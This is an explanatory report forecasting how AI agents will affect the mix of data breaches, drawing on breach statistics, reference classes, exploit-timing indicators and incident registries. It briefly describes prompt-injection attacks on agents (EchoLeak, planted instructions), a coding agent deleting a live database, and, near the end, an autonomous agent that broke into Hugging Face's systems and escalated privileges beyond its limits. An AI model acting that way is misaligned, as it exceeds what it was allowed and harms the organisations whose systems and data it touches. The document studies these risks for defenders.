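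Studies of particular periods disagree about the trend in breaches. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) covers 2005 to September 2017 and reports no significant trend in large breaches overall, but growth of 8% to 19% a year in those caused by hacking. *Dynamic cyber risk estimation with Competitive Quantile Autoregression* (2021) cites earlier work that found no increase in either the number or the size of breaches. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) uses data from US state authorities and shows stable numbers until 2020 and a rise afterwards. A forecaster who extended the flat trend in 2019 would have missed that rise.

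Doubling in two years means growth of 41% a year, more than twice the fastest rate for hacking in the 2019 study. A forecast that exploited flaws will double by the 2028 DBIR therefore needs a specific reason, such as cheaper exploits. The recorded number tripled between the last two editions, but much of the increase may have come from Verizon's new sources.

Breach counts also jump around more than independent events would. If breaches were independent, a yearly count that averaged 600 would have a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of about 24. The 2019 study instead fitted a negative binomial distribution, for which

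variance = mean + mean² ÷ θ

where a smaller θ means that events are more clustered. With an illustrative θ of 10, the standard deviation is about 190, so a count of 400 or 800 would be unremarkable.

Breaches cluster because one flaw or one supplier can expose hundreds of organisations at once. Peters and Eian explain the same problem for machines within a company. Adding up each machine's risk gives the right average, but the chance of a very bad week depends on how often machines are compromised together, and their method relies on simplifying assumptions about that. For agents, a single campaign like the Drift thefts, with 700 victims, would make up 3.5% of a dataset of 20,000 breaches, so the agent share could easily be close to zero in one edition of the dataset and several percentage points in the next.

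Late reports are easier to correct for. Insurers have long estimated how many claims have been incurred but not reported (IBNR), and researchers have applied the same idea to breaches. If 60% of breaches in past years were reported within six months, 300 reports after six months suggest a total of 500. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) describes a model that lets the reporting delay change over time and gives a range for the total. Nobody has data on enough past agent breaches to know the usual delay, so for now a forecaster would have to use the delay for a similar route, such as stolen tokens.

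### Three past transitions as a reference class

Reference-class forecasting starts from what happened in similar cases, then considers what is special about the current one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrated the need for it with his own experience on a team writing a school curriculum. The team expected to finish within about two and a half years but took eight. After the team made that estimate, one member recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

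*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes the adjustment as moving the best guess towards the average of the class and widening the forecast range towards the range of the class. For deployed agents, the class available here is smartphones, cloud infrastructure and SaaS.

| Technology | Delay before a visible effect on breaches | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | More than 5 years | Calls, texts and other non-email deception in 7% of breaches by 2026, not all of it by phone |
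| Cloud infrastructure | 3 to 4 years, or 5 to 6 if adoption is dated earlier | Misconfiguration up by almost 5 points in one edition |
| SaaS | 10 to 13 years from the OAuth standard to the large token thefts | Supplier involvement without an exploited flaw up from at least 5% to at least 16% in two editions |

Even with the shortest of these delays, the cloud's three years, the effect of agents would be visible in the 2029 DBIR at the earliest, so based on this class, deployed agents' share of breaches in the 2028 edition would be close to zero. The worked case, with three breaches per 100, therefore assumes that agents will affect breaches faster than any of these technologies did.

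Three cases are a very small class. If agents were a fourth case drawn from the same pool, the chance of their falling outside the range of the other three would be

2 ÷ (3 + 1) = 50%

The chance becomes tiny when there are many cases. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) forecast Amazon's sales growth using a class of 1,073 firms chosen from 109,792 candidates. The same formula gives about 0.2% for this class.

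The 50% is optimistic because the three cases are not a random sample. People remember smartphones, cloud infrastructure and SaaS partly because they ended up in security reports. Technologies that had no visible effect on breaches are missing, so the class overstates the effect a new technology usually has. A class chosen for fast adoption might include video conferencing, which spread through offices within weeks in 2020, and could give a much shorter delay. The cases are also not independent, since the same companies adopted cloud infrastructure and SaaS in the same years, and the Drift intruder used both.

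The delays also depend on what counts as the effect. The 10 to 13 years for SaaS is the time until the token thefts, but criminals were getting into online mailboxes with stolen passwords years earlier. Counting those break-ins as the effect would bring the SaaS delay much closer to the cloud delay.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) warns that choosing a reference class is harder when a project involves new technology, and that the method can miss outcomes beyond any precedent. Both warnings apply here. The precedents are good evidence that deployed agents will not dominate the mix immediately, but poor evidence of how large their effect could be.

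Yearly changes in the DBIR's shares provide another reference class. Over the last three editions, the share for exploited flaws rose by 5 points and then 11. Credential abuse, counted under consistent rules, fell by 9 and then 6, and phishing stayed at about 16% between the last two editions. The median change is 6 points in a year, and agents probably caused little of it. Five changes are a small sample, and they are linked because a gain in one route's share reduces the share left for others. But they suggest that a forecast for an existing route needs a range of at least 6 points either side, before accounting for the effect of agents.

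### What makes agents different

Agents differ from the earlier technologies in at least three ways, and each affects different terms in the formula.

Adoption is faster, which raises the number of organisations exposed. In its 2026 edition, Verizon reported that 45% of employees regularly used AI on corporate devices, up from 15% a year earlier. About two-thirds of the people using AI services on those devices used non-company accounts. These figures cover all AI, not just agents. But if employees adopt agents in the same way, companies that never decided to deploy one will be exposed too. They will also have no logs from those accounts, which lowers the chance of detection. If exposure doubled while detection halved, the recorded number of agent breaches would stay the same.

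Agents also act without a person, which mainly affects the success rate. A phishing email fails if nobody opens it, while an agent may read every message in a mailbox. It is easier to estimate the success rate by breaking it into steps. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) does this for an attack on a large company, separating the chance that attackers can get hold of a capable model from the chance that they succeed with it. For planted instructions:

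success rate = chance the agent reads the text × chance it obeys × chance the data can get out

With illustrative values of 50%, 10% and 20%, the success rate is 1%. Reducing any one of the three to zero closes the route, so Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak could work even though the model could still be manipulated. Detection probably falls as well, because there is no employee to become suspicious afterwards and call the security team.

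Attackers use agents too, which changes the other breach routes. Unlike cloud servers and smartphones, which criminals also used, agents can plan and carry out a break-in. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, describes the main effect as "attack compression", meaning that each step takes less time, skill, money or coordination. He expects attackers to find smaller companies worth targeting, which would expose more organisations through long-standing routes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes agents attacking at a speed and scale that human teams could not match, which would also increase the number of attempts.

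More breaches through the old routes reduce the share that comes through deployed agents. In the worked case, three agent breaches make up 2.2% of the total. They would make up 2.8% if exploited flaws had not doubled.

Murray and colleagues estimated how much AI helps attackers in nine types of attack. No single factor explained the increase in risk across them. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, and the estimates reflected limits such as infrastructure and the risk of being caught. The AI of the time increased risk most in simple phishing, while phishing's share in the DBIR was flat. These findings could be consistent, because Murray and colleagues measured total damage in dollars against a world without AI, and much of the gain could come from fraud that never appears as a breach.

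These results are only a rough guide, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Human experts supplied estimates for one of the nine attacks, while an AI model simulated experts for the rest and tended to give lower figures. The "state of the art" scenario dates from October 2025, so the other scenario, in which AI can solve every task in two hacking benchmarks, is probably closer to the models of late 2026. Murray and colleagues did not model how defenders would respond, and a good response could lower some success rates.

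### Stating the result

A single figure like 2.2% does not show how uncertain the terms behind it are. Murray and colleagues asked nine experts for a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and how confident they were that the truth lay between them. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew values at random from the resulting distributions, calculated the outcome and repeated this many times. Each draw took all its values from the same expert to preserve patterns in that person's estimates, such as pessimism about several terms.

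The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% and a quantity has no upper limit. The number of attempts should therefore usually get the widest range in the breach formula.

A small version of the method can be worked by hand. This example assumes a 25% chance that breaches through exploited flaws grow by a fifth, a 50% chance that they double and a 25% chance that they triple. It also assumes that deployed agents add 1, 3 or 12 breaches for every 100 that occur today, with the same respective probabilities. The other routes stay as in the worked case. The table gives the resulting share for deployed agents.

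| Agent breaches added | Exploited flaws up by a fifth (25%) | Exploited flaws double (50%) | Exploited flaws triple (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (25%) | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 (50%) | 2.7% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| 12 (25%) | 9.9% | 8.2% | 6.8% |

A forecaster could report this as a 75% chance that the agent share stays below 3% and a 25% chance that it lies between 7% and 10%. The average, 3.4%, is a poor summary because no outcome in the table is close to it. If analysts recognised only one agent breach in three, the published share would be below 4% in every case. In all nine combinations, phishing's share falls from today's 16% to between 9% and 15%, even though the number of phishing breaches never changes.

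The table treats the two uncertainties as independent, but they are probably correlated, since better models would help attackers both exploit flaws and manipulate agents. If high growth in one always came with high growth in the other, the 9.9% outcome could not happen, and the highest agent share would be 6.8%.

Separate forecasts of each route's share can contradict one another, because the shares must add up to 100%. For example, different specialists might forecast 45% for exploited flaws, 18% each for phishing and credential abuse, 10% for pretexting, 8% for agents and 30% for everything else. Each figure might look reasonable alone, but they add up to 129%. Dividing them all by 1.29 would fix the total, but it would also cut exploited flaws to 35% even though no one had changed their mind about flaws. It is better to ask each specialist for a count of breaches and calculate the shares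 from those counts.

The average shares from a simulation always add up to 100%, but the upper ends of their ranges usually add up to more, because the routes cannot all reach their highest shares in the same year.

Comparing two routes avoids some of these problems. Today there are about 1.9 breaches through exploited flaws for each one through phishing, and in the worked case there are 3.9. A new category for agents would hardly affect this ratio unless it took many cases from either route, but a change in Verizon's contributors still could.

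Forecasts with probabilities can be scored once the data arrive. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 25% chance to an agent share above 5% would score 0.06 if the share stayed below that and 0.56 if it went above. One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so it helps to forecast every route for several editions. It also helps to write down in advance which categories will count as agent breaches.

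## Early signs that the mix is changing

Verizon's figures for the year to October 2027 will probably not appear until spring 2028. A forecaster who wants to adjust an estimate sooner needs leading indicators, which tend to change before the breach mix does. Security companies publish dozens of possible indicators, but most rise every year regardless of what happens to breaches.

A good indicator meets three conditions. Someone measures it the same way several times a year. It can't rise much unless attackers do more or organisations become more exposed. And it moved before an earlier shift in the mix of breaches, because otherwise there is no evidence that it gives early warning.

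### Testing indicators on past shifts

Mobile malware counts were frequent, but criminals could produce new samples automatically, and phones stayed rare in breach records while the counts soared.

Scans for open cloud storage are a better early sign. Anyone could repeat them, and a store is either readable by strangers or not. Researchers began searching for open databases in about 2015, two to three years before the rise in misconfiguration breaches, which Verizon dates to 2017 or 2018. But the researchers' searches added to the number of recorded breaches, so the scans were not independent of the breaches.

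The volume of stolen passwords for sale was a poor guide to the Snowflake thefts. At least one of the infections behind them dated from more than three years earlier, so the supply of passwords did not show when the thefts would come. Sellers also repackage old collections, which can inflate the volume. In the DBIR edition that covers the Snowflake thefts, the share of breaches that began with credential abuse fell from 31% to 22%. A count of working logins to accounts without multifactor authentication would have been a better warning, but only Snowflake and its customers could have made one.

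### Additions to the KEV catalogue

CISA adds flaws to its KEV catalogue throughout the year, requires evidence of exploitation, and has no product to sell. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV additions by month* gives monthly totals, which can be grouped into the DBIR's November-to-October reporting years.

| DBIR edition | Year ending | Flaws added to KEV | Exploited flaws as first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | October 2023 | 177 | about 15% |
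| 2025 | October 2024 | 177 | 20% |
| 2026 | October 2025 | 252 | 31% |
| 2027 | October 2026 | 313 | not yet published |

The catalogue showed no sign of the first rise in the last column. It grew by 42% in the year of the second rise, but that rise may be largely due to Verizon's new data sources. Matching one rise out of two is weak support for using the catalogue as an early sign. The catalogue also moved at the same time as the breaches, so it gives earlier warning only because it is published faster. The catalogue's figure of 313 was complete about six months before Verizon's 2027 edition is due. It suggests that breaches through exploited flaws kept growing, although their share of all breaches also depends on how common the other routes are.

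KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog between 1 January and 27 November, up from 224 in the same period of 2025. Four-fifths of the increase came after July, with 152 additions compared with 72 in the same months of 2025.

The number of flaws that CISA marks as used in ransomware campaigns did not increase. It was 28 in 2026, compared with 29 previously. Ransomware is involved in almost half of the breaches in the DBIR, so this is a reason to expect a smaller effect on the mix than the 45% growth implies. However, CISA can mark flaws later, so the 2026 figure may rise.

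CISA's own practice also affects the count. It added 226 flaws in March 2022 alone, while it was still filling the new catalogue. It is selective too, adding 146 flaws in the first half of 2026, while the security company VulnCheck added 495 to its broader list (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). VulnCheck's list is easier to inflate because it grows when new organisations start reporting attacks. CrowdSec, a security company that VulnCheck added as a source in 2025, was the first to report 64 of the 495.

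### Time from disclosure to exploitation

If attackers use AI to turn newly published flaws into working attacks, the gap between publication and exploitation should shrink. That would raise the success rate in the forecast, because fewer victims would have installed the fix. Published figures for this gap differ by more than nine months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives Mandiant's mean for 2025 as about minus seven days, so attacks typically began before a fix existed. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) gives a median of 272 days. Rapid7's figures, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*, lie in between.

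| Source | Measure | Latest value | Earlier value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Mean time to exploit, Mandiant, 2025 | −7 days | not given |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Median from publication to KEV listing, Rapid7, 2025 | 5 days | 8.5 days |
| Garrity | Median from publication to evidence of exploitation, first half of 2026 | 80 days | 120 days in 2025 |
| Heaton | Median from publication to KEV listing, whole catalogue | 272 days | not given |

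Both extremes depend heavily on the method. A few flaws that attackers used for months before anyone noticed can pull a mean below zero, even if most attacks come after the fix. Heaton's median covers 1,656 flaws, more than half of which (866) CISA added to its catalogue in 2021 and 2022. Many of those were already old, so their gaps reflect when CISA started the catalogue.

A surge in published flaws can also shorten the gap between publication and exploitation without any attacker working faster. Suppose that each year attackers exploit ten flaws within a week of publication and ten others a year after publication. If the number of published flaws doubles and stays at that level, and attackers exploit the same proportion at the same speeds, quick cases rise to 20 immediately, but slow cases stay at ten until the following year. Quick cases rise from 50% to 67% of the total and the median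 gap falls, then both return to their original levels.

*71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Rapid7's finding for the third quarter of 2026, when vulnerabilities were being published at about twice January's rate. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) puts the share at 63% for 332 exploited flaws tracked between late 2024 and mid-2026. The two companies watch different systems, so the eight-point difference can't be read as a trend.

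Garrity's data are a better test because he also counted the flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. There were about 200 in the first half of 2026, in line with 2024 and 2025. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. So the median dropped from 120 to 80 days without an increase in the earliest attacks, which matter most to a typical organisation because it needs 43 days to fix a known exploited flaw. Garrity concluded that the effect of AI had been overhyped. That conclusion has some credibility because VulnCheck sells early warnings about exploited flaws and would profit from alarm, but it predates the autumn's attacks.

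Evidence from later in the year points the other way. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August, more than the 127 in all of 2025. They attributed the increase to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws that already had fixes, and thought AI might be helping attackers work out exploits by comparing a product before and after its fix. After an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust software, one group was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within the week. In November, Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, described a framework that exploited patched flaws without human input.

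Attacks can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI. Mandiant found that the median time for one criminal group to hand its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell because the first group had begun installing the second group's tools during the initial break-in.

Laboratory tests give the earliest warning. The Korean news site Digital Today reports that Anthropic's Mythos model produced its first demonstration exploit for a known Windows flaw in about half an hour. Such tests show what attackers could do once they have similar models, perhaps months later, but not how many will try.

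### Flaws in agent software

The total number of published flaws is the easiest figure to find but the least useful. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the 2026 total passed 100,000 by mid-November, although experts had projected 96,000 for the whole year as recently as September. Part of the growth comes from a rule change that lets more organisations issue CVE identifiers. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, therefore does not divide exploited flaws by published ones. Garrity does, and finds that the ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in early 2026. The fall may reflect how many flaws people register more than what attackers do.

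Flaws that AI finds are often serious. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of them could let an attacker run code remotely. But attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, about the same rate as for all flaws.

The better measure of breaches through deployed agents is the number of exploited flaws in the software that companies use to build and run those agents. Garrity found 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, or 5.7% of the 495 exploited flaws. These products include agents, gateways and workflow software, but also tools for training models. In some of the attacks, intruders got into systems running Langflow, a tool for building agents, stole login details and tried to move further into the network. According to Digital Today, attackers used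 one Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure.

This indicator is available twice a year and probably leads the DBIR by about a year. It is fairly hard to inflate because it requires evidence of an attack, but there is no earlier shift to test it against. It helps estimate two terms in the forecast, the number of organisations exposed and the number of attempts on each.

Specialist databases of AI flaws are too sparse to show whether the mix of breaches is changing. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 40 vulnerabilities in the public database AVID, all entered in 2022 or 2023. The sample report it reproduces from 2025 describes a model's bias against certain countries, not a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a network.

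### Exposed and forgotten agents

The closest equivalent to a scan for open cloud storage comes from Arrakis, a company that sells security for AI agents. It examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks (Pogorelec 2026, *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*). About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days, but these dormant agents still held their keys and connections. An outsider could start about a quarter of them by sending a request to a web address that did not check the sender's identity.

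About 19% of all enabled agents (76% × 25%) were both open to outsiders and dormant by the 60-day definition. Since 22.9% of all agents had some kind of unsecured trigger, roughly four in five exposed agents were unused. Some agents run only once every three months, so the 180-day figure is a safer measure of neglect. By that measure, about 11% of agents would be both dormant and exposed, if the same 25% exposure rate applies.

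An outsider who can start an agent can't necessarily steal data. Triggering a weekly sales report, for example, may only send it to the usual recipients twice. To steal data, the outsider also needs the agent to accept instructions from the request or send its output somewhere the outsider can read. The customers of one security company are also not a random sample, and Arrakis has an interest in reporting a high number. But anyone can verify an open trigger by testing it, and repeating the study would show whether organisations were closing such triggers. If agents follow the same pattern as the cloud, exposed agents would increase two to three years before a visible rise in breaches.

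The figures from Sophos are less useful. The company's July 2026 warning, described in *AI Agents Now the Enterprises Fastest Growing Exposed Attack Surface* (Palmer, 2026), relies on a finding by BeyondTrust, another security vendor, that the number of active agents grew by 466.7% in a year. A rise from three agents to 17 would give the same percentage as a rise from 3,000 to 17,000. The figure also includes all active agents, whether or not an outsider could reach them.

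### Non-human identities

Accounts, keys and tokens that belong to software now far outnumber those that belong to people. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey of 2,930 security leaders, puts the ratio at 109 to one. The company has a commercial interest in this finding because it bought the identity security firm CyberArk for $25 billion in February. SiliconANGLE's *Idira launches as Palo Alto Networks extends CyberArk tech* (2026) reported the ratio in its coverage of the resulting product.

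Jarmolowicz (2026), in *Non-human identities are outnumbering humans*, an article from a company that distributes security software, says that there were 82 machine identities per person a year earlier and that about 79 of the current 109 are AI agents. That leaves about 30 other machine identities per person. Unless agents already made up at least 52 of the previous year's 82, the number of other identities per person must have fallen, even though companies were connecting more software. It is more likely that respondents relabelled existing accounts as agents.

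The ratio of machine to human identities can understate growth in the number of accounts to protect when human identities grow too. According to Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*, companies expect machine identities to grow by 77% over the next year and human ones by 56%. The ratio would then rise only from 109 to about 124 (109 × 1.77 ÷ 1.56).

Even an accurate ratio could mislead, because a company that replaced one powerful, permanent key with 50 narrow ones that expire within an hour would raise its ratio while reducing its risk. Counting permanent keys would better measure how many organisations are exposed. Arrakis found that 19% of agents used keys or tokens that never expired.

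SpyCloud, which sells protection against stolen logins, claims that non-human identities, such as software accounts, are now the most likely way into a company (Muncaster, 2026, *NHIs Now the Number One Corporate Entry Point for Hackers*). Mandiant's investigators ranked exploited flaws first in 2025, at 32%, followed by voice phishing at 11%. Their ranking doesn't support SpyCloud's claim, but it can't rule it out either, because their categories don't separate human accounts from software accounts.

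### Banned accounts, insurers and regulators

Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the 793 malicious users in its study with Verizon as high or critical risk. A rise in that share would suggest that more capable attackers were relying on AI, which would affect both attempts and success rates. At the same sample size, a rise from seven accounts to 16 would be too large to attribute to chance. But Anthropic sets the ratings and decides whom to ban, and it has published the figure only once. A fall in the share could also be worrying if it happened because the most capable users had moved to open models that no company monitors.

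Insurance claims are hard to inflate because insurers investigate before they pay. Claims come after the breach, so, like the KEV catalogue, they are an early sign only if they are published sooner than other breach data. If a cyber insurer reported claims involving agents every quarter, forecasters would see changes perhaps a year before they appeared in the DBIR, though only among organisations that buy insurance.

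Exclusions, clauses listing what a policy won't cover, are a weaker sign. Lloyd's of London required cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks from March 2023, almost six years after NotPetya, a Russian attack, caused losses at companies around the world. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These apply to general liability policies, which seldom cover data breaches, and they reflect how hard insurers find it to price the risk rather than how often agents cause losses.

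Regulators could supply the most useful data. European law gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data and requires them to describe what happened, who was affected and what they are doing about it, but not whether AI was involved. The Spanish regulator's first agent case came to light because the organisation blamed an agent in its notification, and Japan's totals don't separate attacks that used AI. Adding a question to the form about whether an agent was the way in, the attacker's tool or the cause of a mistake would produce figures within months. Agent breaches would then be more likely to be labelled correctly, so the recorded number would jump in the first year even if nothing else changed. Some victims might also blame an AI attacker because it makes their own security look less negligent.

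### More to attack or faster attackers

KEV additions rise if there are more flaws to exploit or if attackers exploit a larger proportion of them. Credential abuse rises if agents hold more keys or if attackers use agents to try stolen keys faster. The forecast depends on the cause, because a larger attack surface mostly adds breaches through new products and deployed agents, while faster attackers add breaches through every route that used to take skilled work.

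Decoy systems are the best way to tell the difference, because their owner controls how much there is to attack. If a company runs the same 100 decoys for a year and attacks on them double, the extra attacks can't be due to more exposure. VulnCheck runs decoys with real flaws and saw attacks on them using 61 of the 495 flaws it counted as newly exploited. Yearly counts from an unchanged set of decoys would be more informative than that single count. CrowdSec's network of 500,000 servers is larger, but its attack totals grow whenever more people install the software, so a forecaster would need attacks per server.

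The range of products attacked also helps identify the cause. If exploitation speeds up for firewalls, office software and websites alike, the cause is probably a change in the attackers, but if it grows mainly in agent tools, companies have probably added new targets.

So far the evidence fits a larger supply of flaws at least as well as it fits faster attackers. In the first half of 2026, Garrity found 45% more published flaws than in the previous six months but only 10% more exploited ones. If AI had removed the limit on how many exploits attackers can run, they should have started returning to neglected old flaws. But KBY Technologies found that among the flaws CISA added to its list, those numbered 2023 or earlier fell from 50 to 42. The number of suppliers with a listed flaw rose from 92 to 123, which KBY Technologies interprets as attackers targeting less common products. But the number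 of listed flaws grew faster, from 2.4 per supplier to 2.6, so a longer list would explain the wider spread.

The thresholds below are the author's judgement, not published values. They are far enough from the latest figures that ordinary variation should rarely reach them.

| Indicator | Latest value | Threshold | What crossing it would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEV additions in a DBIR year | 313 in the year to October 2026 | 450 in the year to October 2027 | The autumn's pace has lasted; raise the count for exploited flaws in the 2028 edition |
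| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, per half-year (VulnCheck) | about 200 | 300 | More attacks arrive before organisations patch; check decoys to see whether attackers are faster |
| AI products' share of newly exploited flaws (VulnCheck) | 5.7% | 15% | Attackers see agent software as a worthwhile target; raise attempts on deployed agents |
| Enabled agents that are idle and open to outsiders (Arrakis) | about 19% | below 10% | Organisations are cleaning up; lower the exposure of deployed agents |
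| Banned users rated high or critical risk (Anthropic) | under 1% | 2% of a similar sample | More capable attackers are using commercial AI; raise success rates on established routes |
| Breach notifications that record an agent's role | no regular series | a year of figures from one large regulator | Replace the guess about correct labelling with a measured value |

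## Published forecasts and the incidents so far

Several companies have published forecasts about AI agents and breaches, and some are nearly due. One well-documented case would confirm a forecast that a company's own agent will cause a public breach. A forecast that agents will account for a certain share of breaches is harder to test, because that also requires counting the breaches that did not involve agents.

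### What the incident record can show

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, describe a public list of 487 agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, and found 602 candidates, 115 of them duplicates. Every record has a source they could retrieve and a quotation from it. They left out another 52 leads that lacked this support.

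Kumar and colleagues separate events in which somebody suffered a real consequence ("realised harm") from demonstrations that something could go wrong. They count EchoLeak as a demonstration and the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent as realised harm. They also record how each event became public. The table's two right-hand columns cover only events in which a generative AI system itself took the action, and add up the counts that Kumar and colleagues give separately for each level of autonomy.

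| How the event became public | All records | With harm | Generative system acted | With harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Flaw reported to the supplier | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

Harm occurred in 81 (24%) of the 336 records in which a generative system acted. Kumar and colleagues warn that this percentage reflects what they collected and does not measure the risk of running an agent. Of the 336 records, 242 are reported flaws or demonstrations, and only three of those involved harm, compared with 78 (83%) of the other 94. The overall percentage therefore depends mainly on how much security researchers publish. It rises to 31% without one prolific research site, Embrace the Red, and to 40% without the ten largest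 sources.

The same problem affects the registry's figures on autonomy. Harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems, but the two groups contain different types of records. Most of the assistant records describe flaws that researchers reported, while more than half of the fully autonomous records describe real attacks or accidents. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full catalogue the same mixture of record types, the share of records with harm ranged only from 34% to 45% and did not rise steadily with autonomy.

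The ratio of the 81 harmful events to the 22,624 breaches in the 2026 DBIR, about 0.4%, means little because the two counts aren't comparable. One record can cover a whole campaign, so a theft from 700 organisations might count once. Some of the harmful events, such as Replit's deleted database, were not breaches. The registry contains only publicly reported events, while Verizon also receives confidential case files.

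The registry is more useful for showing what kinds of incident have happened. Of the 81 harmful events, 34 (42%) were accidents with no attacker. The true proportion could be quite different, since a deleted database is more likely to make the news than a stolen token. Security tests often miss such accidents. For example, all 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents, use planted instructions.

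The labels call for some caution because one person assigned or settled them, and the second reviewer could see them while checking. The search was in English. Kumar and colleagues disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents. The registry ends just before the attacks of autumn 2026.

Other catalogues include much more. The OECD's monitor covers hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) as well as incidents. One of its entries, *AI Predicted to Drive Sophisticated Cybersecurity Threats by 2026* (2025), is about Experian's forecast, which, according to the entry's summary, reports no specific incidents caused by AI. Citing the monitor's total in support of Experian would therefore count the forecast as evidence for itself. Pustozerova and colleagues use the monitor's data to plot the growth of AI incidents, but they show incidents involving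 agents on a separate line.

All these catalogues miss events that the victims never noticed. Thomson Reuters' *When AI agents go rogue* describes AI companies contacting organisations that did not know an agent had broken into their systems. Those cases became public because the AI companies investigated and disclosed what they found, which a criminal running an open model would have no reason to do.

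### What the surveys count

Surveys produce much larger numbers. IBM (2026) reported in July that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", 56% more than a year earlier. The Ponemon Institute collected the data from 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the study and analysed the results.

The previous year's figure was 16%. In a sample of about 600, the usual margin of error around 25% is three to four percentage points, and somewhat wider here because only some of the breaches were malicious. Chance alone therefore probably does not explain the rise. It is less clear how the respondents knew that attackers had used AI. Most of the attacks involved malware or deepfakes, which are fake versions of a real person's voice or face. An employee may realise afterwards that a voice on the telephone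 was fake, but victims can seldom tell whether a model helped to write malware. Respondents may also have become quicker to suspect AI as they read more about it.

An attacker can use a deepfake or AI-written malware without running an agent, so the one in four is not an estimate for attacker-run agents. It does not cover deployed agents either. The closest figure for those in the same study is the more than 20% of organisations that reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and misconfigured cloud systems (27%), both known problems long before agents.

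The software company Gravitee has published an even higher figure, that 88% of organisations had confirmed or suspected security incidents involving agents. Suspected incidents could include false alarms, and an incident need not involve any loss of data. The Census Bureau found only 18% of American firms using AI of any kind around the end of 2025, so the 88% must come mostly from companies that already run agents rather than from organisations in general. Even for those companies, the figure doesn't measure the number of breaches, since an organisation with one suspicious event counts the same as one with a hundred.

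HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, attributes one in eight AI breaches to agents, not one in eight of all breaches. If a fifth of breached organisations had a breach that targeted AI, as IBM's study suggests, and agents were responsible for one in eight of those, then agents played a part at roughly 2.5% of breached organisations. The two companies asked different people about different things, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but it would still be far below 25%.

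Gravitee and HiddenLayer both profit when customers worry about agents, which gives them a reason to ask broad questions and publicise the most alarming answer. Their figures could still be accurate.

### Whose agent it was

Commentators often use "AI agent breach" both for breaches through an organisation's own agents and for breaches by attackers who use AI agents. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* discusses one case of each together. In the first, at the American repair business Sears Home Services, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases open to anyone on the internet. They held 3.7 million transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the company's chatbots and voice agents. In the second, an AI agent broke into an organisation's internal knowledge system.

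The agent that broke in was a tool for an intrusion. The voice agents at Sears only produced the recordings, which someone then stored without a password, the same mistake that exposed cloud databases years earlier. An analyst would classify the Sears breach as an error, and a forecaster who attributed it to agents would overstate how much agents had changed.

The intrusion by an autonomous agent at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, fits neither group, because the company had not deployed the agent and no criminal had sent it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's article *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* describes how the agent exploited flaws in the company's processing systems, gained further privileges, and carried out the whole intrusion itself. Pustozerova and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of the incident as an example of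 agents exceeding their intended limits and getting into outside systems. Like the unintended intrusions in Anthropic's tests, the intrusion would probably go into breach records as hacking by an outsider, if it counted as a breach at all.

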